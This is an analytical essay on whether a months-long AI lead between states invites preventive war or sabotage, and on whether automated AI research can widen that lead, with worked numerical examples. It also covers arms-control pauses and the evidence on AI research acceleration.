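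A commitment problem can cause a war between states that agree about all the facts. Suppose two evenly matched states divide something equally, and both can see that one of them will be much stronger next year. The rising state would promise to go on taking half to avoid a war now, but nobody can hold it to that promise next year, when it could demand more and get it. The other state may therefore prefer to fight now, even if it expects no attack later, because in Fearon's account it fears the terms it would have to accept in peacetime.

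Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that commitment problems explain some wars better than uncertainty about an opponent does. For much of the 1930s, British governments were unsure what Hitler wanted and made concessions to try to satisfy him. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, they became increasingly sure that he wanted more than they would ever give. Britain went to war knowing more about its enemy than it had when it was making concessions.

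As in Powell's earlier work, the danger comes from large, rapid shifts in power, which he finds also explain preemptive attacks. When striking first is a big advantage, a state that negotiates gives its rival the chance to strike first, which is itself a sudden shift in power.

### What half a year is worth to each side

With AI, the shift might last only months, and an example with invented numbers shows why that matters. Two states share a prize worth 1 every year, such as influence over a region. Each values next year's prize at 0.95 of this year's, so all years together are worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. The states are evenly matched, and each expects half, or 10, if they stay at peace. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize forever, and each side loses 2 to the war's damage. War at even odds is worth 0.5 × 20 − 2 = 8 to each state, less than the 10 from peace, so neither attacks.

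Suppose one state is about to gain a lead in AI that will cut the follower's share from 0.5 to 0.3. If the lead lasts half a year, the follower loses 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. It gets 9.9 by waiting and 8 by fighting, so it waits. If the lead is permanent, the follower loses 0.2 × 20 = 4 and is left with 6, so it does better to attack while the odds are still even.

The follower won't know in advance which kind of lead it faces. If p is the chance of lock-in, the follower's expected loss from waiting is 4p + 0.1(1 − p). This is more than the 2 it would lose in a war when p is above about 49 percent.

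Suppose the leader has a 70 percent chance of winning a war now, but only a 50 percent chance once the follower catches up in six months. If the prize is worth 20 and war reduces the leader's payoff by 2, attacking now is worth 0.7 × 20 − 2 = 12. If the leader waits, it gets 0.7 of the prize for six months and 0.5 from then on, which is worth about 10.1, so it is tempted to attack. If its lead and its 0.7 share were permanent, it would get 14 in peace and have no reason to fight.

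| State | How long the lead lasts | Value of attacking | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower, before the lead opens | Half a year | 8 | 9.9 |
| Follower, before the lead opens | Permanently | 8 | 6 |
| Leader, during the lead | Half a year | 12 | 10.1 |
| Leader, during the lead | Permanently | 12 | 14 |

In this example, a short lead calms the follower and tempts the leader, and a permanent lead does the reverse.

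The follower can't easily prevent an attack by making concessions. Even if it gave up the entire prize for the half-year, the leader's total from peace would rise only to about 10.25, well short of 12. To make up the difference, the follower would have to promise the leader more than half of the prize after catching up, but by then the follower would have reason to break that promise.

A rival can more easily compensate a state for a slow decline than for a fast one. Suppose a state's odds of winning and share of the prize fall from 0.5 to 0.3 over 20 years, by 0.01 a year. Waiting a year lowers the value of fighting only from 8 to 7.8, and its rival can make up for this by giving it 0.59 of this year's prize instead of half. If the whole drop came within a year, even all of this year's prize wouldn't be enough to stop the state from fighting.

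### What the leader's temptation depends on

The leader in the example is no longer tempted to attack if its losses from the war would exceed about 3.9. Losses from a nuclear war between the United States and China would surely be far greater, and Fearon's chapter in Kreps and colleagues gives reasons to doubt that AI could remove that danger. Sabotage or a cyberattack might lead to much smaller losses, especially if the victim couldn't prove who did it, but it would also achieve less. If wrecking some data centres kept the follower behind for one more year, the leader would gain only 0.2, so the attack would be worthwhile only if the leader's losses from it were below 0.2.

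The example also assumes that, within half a year, the leader's technical lead greatly improves its odds in a war. If turning a technical lead into a military advantage takes years, the leader's odds are still even when the follower catches up, so it gains nothing by attacking. Cyber operations are the area where a technical lead is most likely to bring a military advantage sooner.

Another assumption is that the follower gets its full half back once it catches up. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) models a state that has a new weapon while its rival is still trying to get it, and there the follower may have to settle for less than half. With the numbers above, an evenly matched follower would accept as little as 0.4 of the prize, because that is worth 8, the same as going to war. If the leader can keep 0.6 after losing its lead, it gets slightly more than 12 in peace and no longer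 wants to attack.

Bas and Coe find that a leader attacks only if the shift in power is worth more than both sides' combined costs of war. In the example, the shift and the combined costs are both worth 4, which is exactly the threshold. The leader is tempted to attack at 70 percent only because the example assumes that the follower recovers all the way to 50 percent.

A bigger lead makes the temptation harder to remove. Bas and Coe's condition for war, with the discounting and the even odds from the example filled in, is:

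p − c + 19λ(p − 0.5) > 1 + 19λ(2c)

Here p is the leader's chance of winning now, and λ is the follower's chance of catching up each year. War costs each side c = 0.1 a year, which adds up to 2 over the whole future. The 1 on the right is the full prize for one year, the most the follower could offer. The condition is never true at p = 0.7, but at p = 0.8 it is true whenever λ is above about 16 percent.

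This is a problem for the optimistic thesis. A follower seven months behind is almost certain to match the leader's present systems within a year, so λ would be far above 16 percent. A leader about to lose its advantage can't put off the costs of war, as it could if its rival needed decades to catch up.

However, a leader can stay ahead for years despite a short lag, as the United States has. If the leader expects a new advance to replace each one the follower matches, its situation is closer to the last row of the table, where peace is worth 14. The temptation to attack is strongest when the leader thinks its rival is about to catch up permanently or overtake it. Bas and Coe's main model has only one new weapon, so the leader can't renew its advantage. They report that adding later weapons doesn't change the general character of the results, but a state that expects to stay ahead loses much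 less when its rival matches one of them.

The follower may also have more reason to attack than the table suggests. If it expects the leader to attack with a 70 percent chance of winning, its own expected payoff is 0.3 × 20 − 2 = 4. Fighting before the lead opened would have given it 8. Bas and Coe find that fear of a later war can cause an earlier one, even when neither state has the new weapon yet. A follower that would prefer to wait out a six-month lead might attack because it doesn't trust the leader to wait too.

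States might avoid preventive war by bargaining over power itself. In the basic model of *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011), shifts in power never lead to war if states can trade sources of their strength, such as weapons, as well as whatever they are disputing. A rising state can then give up some of its future strength, which is more credible than promising not to use it. One of Chadefaux's historical examples is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Bas and Coe assume that such deals are impossible because neither side can monitor the other well enough. Whether bargaining of this kind could prevent an attack over an AI lead depends largely on which assumption is closer to the truth.

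### How likely an attack is

The most direct study of this danger is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Burdette and Demelash of RAND, an American policy research organisation. They ask whether AGI would tempt states to go to war, either to keep its advantages for themselves or to deny them to a rival, and examine three scenarios in which the pressure to attack could lead to preventive war. They conclude that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions.

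Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables that Burdette and Demelash use:

- what kind of shift in power leaders expect
- how effective the different ways of attacking would be
- how much each would cost
- how inevitable leaders think a conflict with the rival is, including a conflict in which the rival makes excessive demands once it is stronger.

The worked example includes all four in some form but greatly simplifies some of them. For instance, war in the example is always decisive, while a real attack on a rival's AI programme might accomplish nothing.

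Burdette and Demelash's ranking of the two motives fits the example, in which a state with a short lead is tempted to attack. They also find that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever gets AGI first. This seems at first to conflict with the example, in which a state with a permanent lead has no reason to fight.

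The two views can be reconciled, because a leader's motive to attack depends on what it expects the attack to achieve. It has no reason to attack if it expects its advantage to vanish within months, or to last, whatever it does. The danger arises when it believes that its lead will close if it does nothing but will last if it stops its rival now. Someone who accepted the whole optimistic thesis wouldn't believe this, because they would expect ideas to keep spreading after the attack and other countries to catch up.

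"Low in absolute terms" is a judgement, since no state has ever had AGI and there is no frequency to measure. Other writers are more worried. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence, and finds a significant risk of war. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, direct a similar argument at people who want the United States to race. The main reason for racing is the belief that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. They argue that if this belief is true, the race itself raises the risk of war between great powers.

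Rendall and colleagues give reasons both for and against expecting a preventive attack. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and so be less likely to start a war over it. A government also seems unlikely to attack a nuclear-armed rival to stop research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might take a similar risk to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very fast. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. An AI race could make a crisis there more likely to become a war, even if neither side would have started one over AI alone.

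### Threatening sabotage to keep the peace

Some people hope that the threat of preventive attack could itself prevent a dangerous race. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) assesses one such proposal, by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. The proposal is called "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under the proposal, rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate AI alone, and because every state would know this, none would try.

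In the worked example, the threat is believable only when the follower fears lock-in. Suppose sabotage is certain to stop the leader from gaining a lead, and the follower would lose 1 from retaliation. The follower has no reason to sabotage a lead that will last half a year, because it would lose 1 to avoid losing 0.1. But it has reason to attack if it thinks the chance of lock-in is above about 23 percent, compared with 49 percent when its only option was war. Means of attack that harm the attacker less could therefore discourage a bid for dominance, but they also make it easier for a frightened government to attack by mistake.

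Rehman and colleagues found serious problems with the proposal, and *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written by one of those researchers, restates the main problems. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible. Intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war. There is also no obvious point at which a state should attack.

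The missing threshold is a particular problem when leads are short, because lags vary so much from one model to the next. A rival that treated every unusually long lag as a bid for dominance would attack far too often, but one that waited until the lead was clearly permanent might act too late.

Analysts disagree somewhat about how much the rival could see. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the American think tank IAPS, argues that China will track American AI closely and that American security probably isn't good enough to stop it. But the paper adds that influential people in China seem more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's approach to AI will lead to superintelligence. They could have excellent information about an American project and still not think it worth attacking.

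Hendrycks and Khoja defended their position in the online publication AI Frontiers, arguing that a state with sole control of superintelligence could probably dominate its rivals completely, and that no rival could trust its assurances. If they are right, other states would have a strong motive for sabotage, but this doesn't answer the objection that those states may lack the means.

Karl Mueller, one of the proposal's critics at RAND, writes in his chapter in Kreps and colleagues that a state can try to avert attacks by making its AI programme harder to damage, threatening to retaliate, or reassuring its rival. Threatening to damage the attacker's AI programme in return may not deter a state that is behind, because it might gladly sacrifice its weaker programme to cripple a stronger one. Some attacks, such as covert sabotage, would also require so few resources that a state might try them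 even with a tiny chance of success.

Mueller warns that these measures can conflict. Deliberately leaving data centres exposed might reassure a rival that it could punish any misuse of AI, but the exposure also invites attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) favour protection. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, so that it could cope with whatever happens on the way to AGI.

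Dispersing data centres and defending them well would reduce both dangers in the worked example. A follower would be less likely to stop a permanent lead by attacking, and a leader would be less likely to make a short lead permanent. But nobody could then easily stop a state that really was making a bid for dominance.

### What governments believe and what they can see

The example supports Mueller's point that stability depends on what leaders expect AI to do. The follower chose war or peace depending on whether it put the chance of lock-in above or below 49 percent, and nobody knows how to measure that chance.

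Mueller therefore advises a leading state not to exaggerate the military potential of AGI when its rival is already nervous. He admits that Washington has limited control over this, because AI companies have strong reasons to make big claims to attract investment. According to Clark, telling leaders how powerful AI may become could help them prepare for it but, if Burdette and Demelash are right, could also make them more willing to attack.

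China's leaders might not want to attack even if they expected the United States to reach AGI first. Mueller suggests that they might prefer to follow closely, copy American discoveries and rely on China to put them to better use. Sabotage would then damage the research they hoped to steal. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. The possibility of copying gives the optimistic thesis some support, since a follower that expects to keep catching up easily has good reason to let the leader continue.

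Sarah Kreps, a political scientist who wrote another chapter in the same volume, thinks the greatest danger comes from ambiguity, because states that can't tell how far a rival has got, or what it intends, tend to assume the worst. She argues that the period before AGI arrives is the dangerous one, and that moving through it quickly could be safer than drawing it out, as long as states can observe one another's progress. She suggests that published test results and the amount of computing power in use could provide enough information without revealing how the models work.

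Kreps's argument depends heavily on that openness, and she concedes that states face a prisoner's dilemma over it, because a state that reveals its progress may suffer if its rival conceals its own. She also assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If progress is much faster, states will have less time to agree on what to reveal, though the ambiguous period will also be shorter.

Openness has a deeper problem in Bas and Coe's model, where secrecy protects the follower from attack. If the follower's chance of success rises over time, the leader can do best by waiting to attack until the follower is close. A leader that sees everything knows when that moment has come, but one that sees little has only a rough idea of when its rival will succeed. It may never see the danger as urgent enough to justify a war, and the follower may catch up before it acts.

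Kreps is worried about a different mistake from the one that worries Bas and Coe. Openness helps if the follower wrongly thinks a short lead will become permanent, because the follower can see itself catching up, but it does harm if the leader is considering an attack and only needs to know when to launch it. Accurate public measurements of the AI lead could have both effects at once.

### Reassuring a rival for a few months

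A leader could also try to convince its rival that it won't abuse its advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States, if it got powerful AI well before anyone else, might show that it wouldn't use AI to threaten other countries' survival, even if it could.

If a rival is certain that the United States will gain a decisive strategic advantage and wants to use it, Patell and Guest doubt that their proposals would be enough. But a rival might doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one to destroy other countries. The rival might also think that the advantage would be temporary, in which case reassurance has to last only until the rival catches up or gains some other advantage.

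In the example, suppose the leader promises to keep taking half of the prize while it is ahead. Breaking the promise and taking 0.7 would gain it 0.1 if its lead lasted half a year, but 4 if the lead were permanent. A penalty worth slightly more than 0.1, such as damage to its reputation, would therefore make the promise believable with the half-year lead, while a permanent lead would require a penalty 40 times as large. Patell and Guest are sceptical about big penalties of this kind, partly because American voters may not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary when the country benefits.

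They describe two other obstacles. The "power shift problem" is that a state's behaviour today may be a poor guide to how it would behave with far more power. The "type shift problem" is that its leaders, or their aims, may change. A short lead should help with the type shift problem, because there is less time for a new government to come in or for the present one to become more aggressive. It doesn't help much with the power shift problem if the capability gap is large during the lead.

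A government's promise might also have to cover companies it doesn't control. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The analysts treated a private company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A rival that thinks this way won't be much reassured by a White House promise if American laboratories keep announcing that they are close to superintelligence.

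A promise not to attack is harder to believe than a promise not to demand a larger share. The leader in the example gains only 0.1 from half a year of unequal terms, but 1.9 from using that half-year to start a war, so the penalty for attacking would have to be about 19 times as large. A lead that will soon end makes it easier to believe that the leader won't demand a larger share, but not that it won't attack, because the purpose of attacking would be to keep the lead from ending. Patell and Guest also consider foreclosure guarantees, which are steps that would make it difficult or impossible for the leader to destroy its rival. If such steps were feasible, the follower wouldn't have to rely on the leader's fear of a penalty.

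## Whether automated AI research makes a small lead grow

In the worked example of preventive war, the follower would wait out a six-month lead but might fight to prevent a permanent one. The usual explanation of how a brief lead could become permanent is compounding, in which the leader's better AI speeds up its AI research and so widens the lead.

AI systems already do part of the work of building their successors. If better systems do this work faster, the state with the best systems should also improve them fastest, and its lead should grow. After enough rounds, the leader could have a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest give this compounding as one reason the United States might get powerful AI well before other countries, though they think it is far from clear that a decisive advantage is possible.

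In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the lag between the leading project and the next one with the length of the takeoff, meaning the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, a project that is a few months ahead will almost certainly complete it before its rival starts. If it lasts many years, several projects will probably go through it together, perhaps without any of them ever getting far ahead. A takeoff lasting months could go either way.

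In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected a fast takeoff. He thought automated researchers could make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less, and that whoever got superintelligence first would have a decisive military advantage.

Dario Amodei made a more cautious claim in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025. He wrote that if China couldn't get millions of advanced chips, only the United States and its allies would have the most powerful models, at least for a while, and that this temporary lead might become durable because AI can help make smarter AI. His concern was almost purely with relative gains, since he said he wanted to deny China military dominance but not the benefits of AI in science and medicine.

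Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is well placed to know how much AI helps AI researchers, but his company competes with DeepSeek and would benefit from a shortage of chips in China. He also wrote that even if the United States and China had equally good AI, China might take a commanding lead by putting more talent and money into military uses.

### What a fixed lag can hide

Faster research can enlarge the leader's advantage even if the lag never changes. Suppose the follower always reaches the leader's level exactly seven months later, and capability grows g-fold each year. Then:

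leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = g^(7/12)

If capability grows threefold a year, the leader has 1.9 times the follower's capability. The ratio is 3.8 at tenfold growth and about 15 at hundredfold growth. "Capability" here could mean effective compute, which is roughly the computing power a developer would need to train an equally good model with older methods.

The gap therefore depends on whether growth is steady, speeding up or slowing down. In each row below, the follower is seven months behind at the end of every year:

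| Growth | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 3-fold, so leader has 1.9 times | 3-fold, 1.9 times | 3-fold, 1.9 times |
| Accelerating | 3-fold, 1.9 times | 10-fold, 3.8 times | 100-fold, 15 times |
| Slowing | 10-fold, 3.8 times | 3-fold, 1.9 times | 1.5-fold, 1.3 times |

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) warns in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that self-improving AI would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. He points out that this could happen without an unusual growth curve. If automation made everything happen ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace, and a seven-month lag would equal almost six years of that progress.

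Whether a gap counts as large depends partly on the scale used to measure it. A system that fails once in 1,000 steps is ten times as reliable as one that fails once in 100, yet their success rates per step, 99.9 and 99 percent, look almost the same. Hardly anyone would notice the difference on a job of one step, but on a job of 500 steps that must all go right, the first system succeeds 61 percent of the time and the second less than 1 percent.

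### When the lag grows as well

Ord examines a common way of modelling the feedback:

rate of improvement = k × A^r

A is capability, k is a constant and r describes the returns to better AI. If r is 1, capability grows by the same percentage every year. As AI improves, that percentage falls if r is below 1 and rises if r is above 1.

If both states follow this equation with the same k and r, the follower always reaches each level of capability seven months after the leader. Feedback alone changes only how large a capability gap that lag produces. With r at 2, for example, the leader's capability becomes infinite on a particular date. A year before that date, the leader is 1.6 times as capable as the follower. Three months before, it is 3.3 times as capable, and one month before, 8 times. Real systems would hit some limit first, but the gap could become very large before they did.

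For the lag itself to grow, the leader has to be able to improve faster than the follower did at the same level. The likeliest reason is computing power. Ord describes a version of the equation, adapted from the economics of innovation, in which A is the amount of research work an AI system can do with a given amount of computing power, C:

rate of improvement = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

Here δ is a constant for how productive research is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, is lower when researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work, and β is higher when good ideas run out faster. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.5, a state with a tenth of its rival's computing power improves less than a third as fast as the rival would from the same level.

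Suppose a leader seven months ahead improves tenfold a year and its follower only threefold. After a year, the follower is 13 months behind, and the leader's capability is about 13 times the follower's, up from 3.8 times. Amodei fears that chips could create this kind of advantage, which would last because one side can't get enough hardware rather than because it started a few months late.

### Theft, copying and the limits of research

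In these equations, each state does all its own research. In practice, followers copy the leader, and Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

Stealing the leader's best model would be the most powerful way to catch up, because the thief would get an automated researcher as well as a finished product. Suppose the leader is improving a hundredfold a year and is 15 times as capable as its rival. If the rival steals the newest model and needs a month to get it running, the leader will then be only about 1.5 times as capable. But a rival short of computing power could not run as many copies of the model as the leader, so it would start to fall behind again and have to keep stealing.

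Learning from published ideas and training on a rival's outputs are slower, because the follower still has to train its own model, which might take three months. In that time, the leader would become 1.3 times as capable if capability grew threefold a year, and 3.2 times as capable if it grew a hundredfold. A follower that stays close by copying today could therefore fall far behind if research sped up, even if nobody made copying harder.

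Computing power also limits the leader, since automated researchers still have to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments are equally important. In this model, researchers who work ten times as fast make discoveries only about three times as fast, because their computing power for experiments stays the same. The rate at which AI systems improve rises by even less, since part of their improvement comes from bigger training runs, and faster researchers don't increase the size of those runs.

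Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, acknowledges that progress could stall if chips or electricity run short, or if AI never learns to judge which problems are worth working on. The company thinks a stall is unlikely because every ability it can measure has so far kept improving along the same curve. On judgement, it adds that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that AI already does this well.

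David Thorstad, another philosopher, doubts that self-improvement would be explosive at all. Rendall and colleagues count his *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* among the strongest arguments for this view. He stresses that good ideas get harder to find. Chipmakers, for instance, now need many times more researchers to double the density of their chips than they did in the early 1970s. He also argues that huge increases in computing power have brought much slower improvements in what computers can do.

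Ord's paper contains a partial answer to the second argument. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate on the usual rating scale, but that scale is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. The first argument is harder to answer. It amounts to the claim that β is large, and Ord thinks measurements of AI progress are too rough to settle the matter if the true values are near the borderline.

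Ord puts most weight on how long one trip round the feedback loop takes, which earlier models of the loop neglected. He calls this the generation time. An AI system can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but he expects those improvements to run out quickly if the model inside stays the same. Improving the first, longest stage of a model's training takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-printing machines takes decades.

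A leader's advantage in capability depends heavily on how many loops of automated research it can finish within its lead. Suppose each loop makes its AI 1.5 times as capable. If a loop takes three and a half months, a leader with a seven-month lead is two loops ahead, and its AI is 2.25 times as capable as its rival's. If a loop takes one month, the same leader is seven loops ahead, and its AI is about 17 times as capable.

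Ord thinks the time between AI generations will probably reach a minimum, and he sketches what might happen if it does. Growth is steady while people do the research, then accelerates as AI takes over the work and the time between generations shrinks. Once that time can't get any shorter, growth is steady again but far faster, until the systems approach some ceiling set by hardware, training data or intelligence itself.

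If a follower went through the same stages seven months later, the gap would widen, stay wide for a time and then close as the follower approached the ceiling the leader had already reached. Compounding alone, then, would not lock in the lead. The leader would also have to use its advantage while the gap was wide, or have enough extra computing power to give it a higher ceiling.

### Evidence that research is speeding up

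Anthropic's June essay gives internal figures on how much AI helps. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI. On a standard exercise in making a small training program run faster, Anthropic's models achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025 and a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

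Engineers can write far more code without their models improving any faster, so these figures are weak evidence of compounding. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure how fast the models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 people and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025.

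The estimate rests largely on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR suggested two possible reasons for that lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

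*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos Preview and the same pace before and after it. The unreleased internal models don't fit that pattern, and adding the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

If the lag stays the same, doubling the speed of progress squares the ratio between leader and follower. With threefold growth a year and a seven-month lag, doubling the speed raises the leader's advantage from 1.9 times to 3.6 times. For speedups of 1.1 to 2.9 times, the advantage would be between 2.0 and 6.4 times.

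*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Most of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so research that depends on judgement may not have sped up as much.

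Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculates that for the pace of progress to double, AI must be making Anthropic's researchers perhaps ten times as fast. Staff informally put the speedup at about 12 times. Her calculation supports both sides. Doubling the pace takes an enormous gain in labour, and because ideas get harder to find, that gain has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. But it may well keep growing, and if the acceleration feeds on itself, she writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

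Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The leading company is already withholding knowledge because it could help rivals, including other American companies as well as Chinese ones.

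Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had crossed its early warning threshold.

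According to Cotra, Anthropic stated in an early November filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the acceleration threshold. She interprets METR's findings to mean that Anthropic already has. A company about to sell shares has some reason to sound optimistic about its progress, but METR took no payment from Anthropic.

METR assessed only Anthropic, so it is unclear whether research at other American companies or in China has sped up as much. The lag between the two countries will grow only if Chinese research speeds up by less than American research.

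### Whether the lag has widened

Measured lags had not clearly widened by July 2026. Epoch put the average lag at seven months for 2023 to 2025 and four months for early 2026, or six by a stricter test. On the same index, scaling01's backward-looking estimates for July were 4.4 to 5.3 months.

A shorter lag doesn't mean China was closer in capability. According to Anthropic's essay, the length of task that AI can reliably complete has gone from doubling every seven months to doubling every four. A follower could do tasks half as long as the leader's if it was seven months behind at the old rate or four months behind at the new one. At the new rate, a six-month lag would mean the leader could do tasks 2.8 times as long. Epoch's index matches task length only roughly, but China may well have cut its lag by up to three months without narrowing the gap in capability.

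Backward-looking lags are also slow to register an acceleration. Suppose the leader doubles its speed and a follower seven months behind carries on at the old pace. For the next seven months the follower is still working through levels that the leader passed before it sped up, so the measured lag doesn't move:

| Months since the leader sped up | Measured lag | Gap, in months of progress at the old pace |
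|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 months | 7 |
| 7 | 7 months | 14 |
| 9 | 8 months | 16 |
| 12 | 9.5 months | 19 |

In METR's comparison, Anthropic speeds up from October 2025. Epoch's figures for January to May 2026 therefore fall almost entirely within the period when the lag wouldn't have changed. By July, nine months after the speedup began, a follower that hadn't sped up should have been about eight months behind. scaling01 put China around five months behind, which suggests that Chinese companies had also sped up or were copying faster.

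That reading is less certain because the best American models are not public. American companies may wait longer before releasing a model, so a public lag of five months could mean a true lag of seven and a half, close to the table's figure for a follower that had not sped up. scaling01's estimate that Anthropic was improving much faster than Moonshot is more worrying for China, because the lag will grow if that difference lasts.

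The later forecast that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind is consistent with compounding, but Ahmed attributed the lag partly to export controls and the crackdown on distillation. Those policies could widen the lag even if AI did not speed up AI research. They would also weaken two of the limits on compounding, because Chinese companies would have less computing power and fewer model outputs to learn from.

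### How much feedback would be decisive

A leader is a hundred times as capable as a follower seven months behind only if it has itself improved a hundredfold in the past seven months. The table below gives the speed-up this would take, starting from threefold growth a year:

| Leader's capability compared with follower's | Speed-up needed with a 7-month lag | Speed-up needed with a 4-month lag |
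|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.6 times | 6.3 times |
| 100 times | 7.2 times | 12.6 times |
| 1,000 times | 10.8 times | 18.9 times |

METR's central estimate of a doubling is well below the smallest of these figures. It is still a large change for a single year, and Cotra's extrapolation would take it past every figure in the table within another year.

Nobody knows which row would be decisive, and the answer surely depends on the use. A few-fold advantage might be enough to get into a rival's networks and do serious damage. A thousandfold advantage in research might not be enough to disarm a nuclear power if the leader still had to spend years building sensors and missiles while its rival caught up. The gap would have to last until they were built, but with a fixed lag of seven months, it would shrink as both sides neared the same ceiling.

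The most plausible way for a lead of months to become lasting therefore requires more than fast feedback. The leader's research would have to run perhaps four to ten times as fast as it did before AI took it over, and keep that pace for at least as long as the lag. The follower would have to be unable to steal or copy the results, and have too little computing power to speed up its own research to match.

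Governments may have to judge whether automated research is making a small lead grow before there is enough evidence to know. Ord shows that even careful measurements of growth so far can't settle whether it will explode or level off, because that depends on returns at capability levels nobody has reached yet. Washington and Beijing could look at the same doubling and disagree about whether the lead will still be seven months two years from now.

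## How a short lead affects agreements to slow or limit AI

Two governments that can't tell whether a small lead will grow might agree to slow AI down or cap it. The effect on the lead depends on the kind of agreement. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead and both states would otherwise advance at the same speed.

| Agreement | What happens to the seven-month lead |
|---|---|
| Both pause for six months | Still seven months of work when they restart |
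| The leader alone pauses for six months | Shrinks to one month |
| Both accept a ceiling at the leader's present level | Disappears after seven months |
| Both slow from tenfold to threefold growth a year | Lengthens to about 15 months |
| They share safety methods | May not change |

A joint pause preserves the lead and makes it last longer. A leader seven months ahead would have its newest abilities to itself for seven months in an open race, but for 13 months if both sides paused for six. If it needed a year to build something harmful with a new model, the pause would give it time to finish before the follower caught up. The follower therefore has reason to be wary of a pause that seems even-handed.

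A speed limit works like a partial pause. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a speed limit among Amodei's proposed principles for AI legislation, intended to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. If the limit applies to both states, the capability gap stays the same, but the follower needs longer to close it. If only the leader slows from tenfold to threefold growth, the follower catches up in about 13 months.

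Sharing safety methods shortens the lead if the methods also help the follower build stronger systems. Even if they don't, the follower could catch up faster by moving some of its safety researchers to capabilities work.

### Cheating during a pause

Suppose both states agree to pause and the follower secretly carries on. How much this matters depends on how long the cheating stays hidden:

| Leader discovers the cheating after | Follower works at normal speed | Follower works at double speed |
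|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 months behind | 1 month behind |
| 3.5 months | 3.5 months behind | Level |
| 7 months | Level | 7 months ahead |
| 9 months | 2 months ahead | 11 months ahead |

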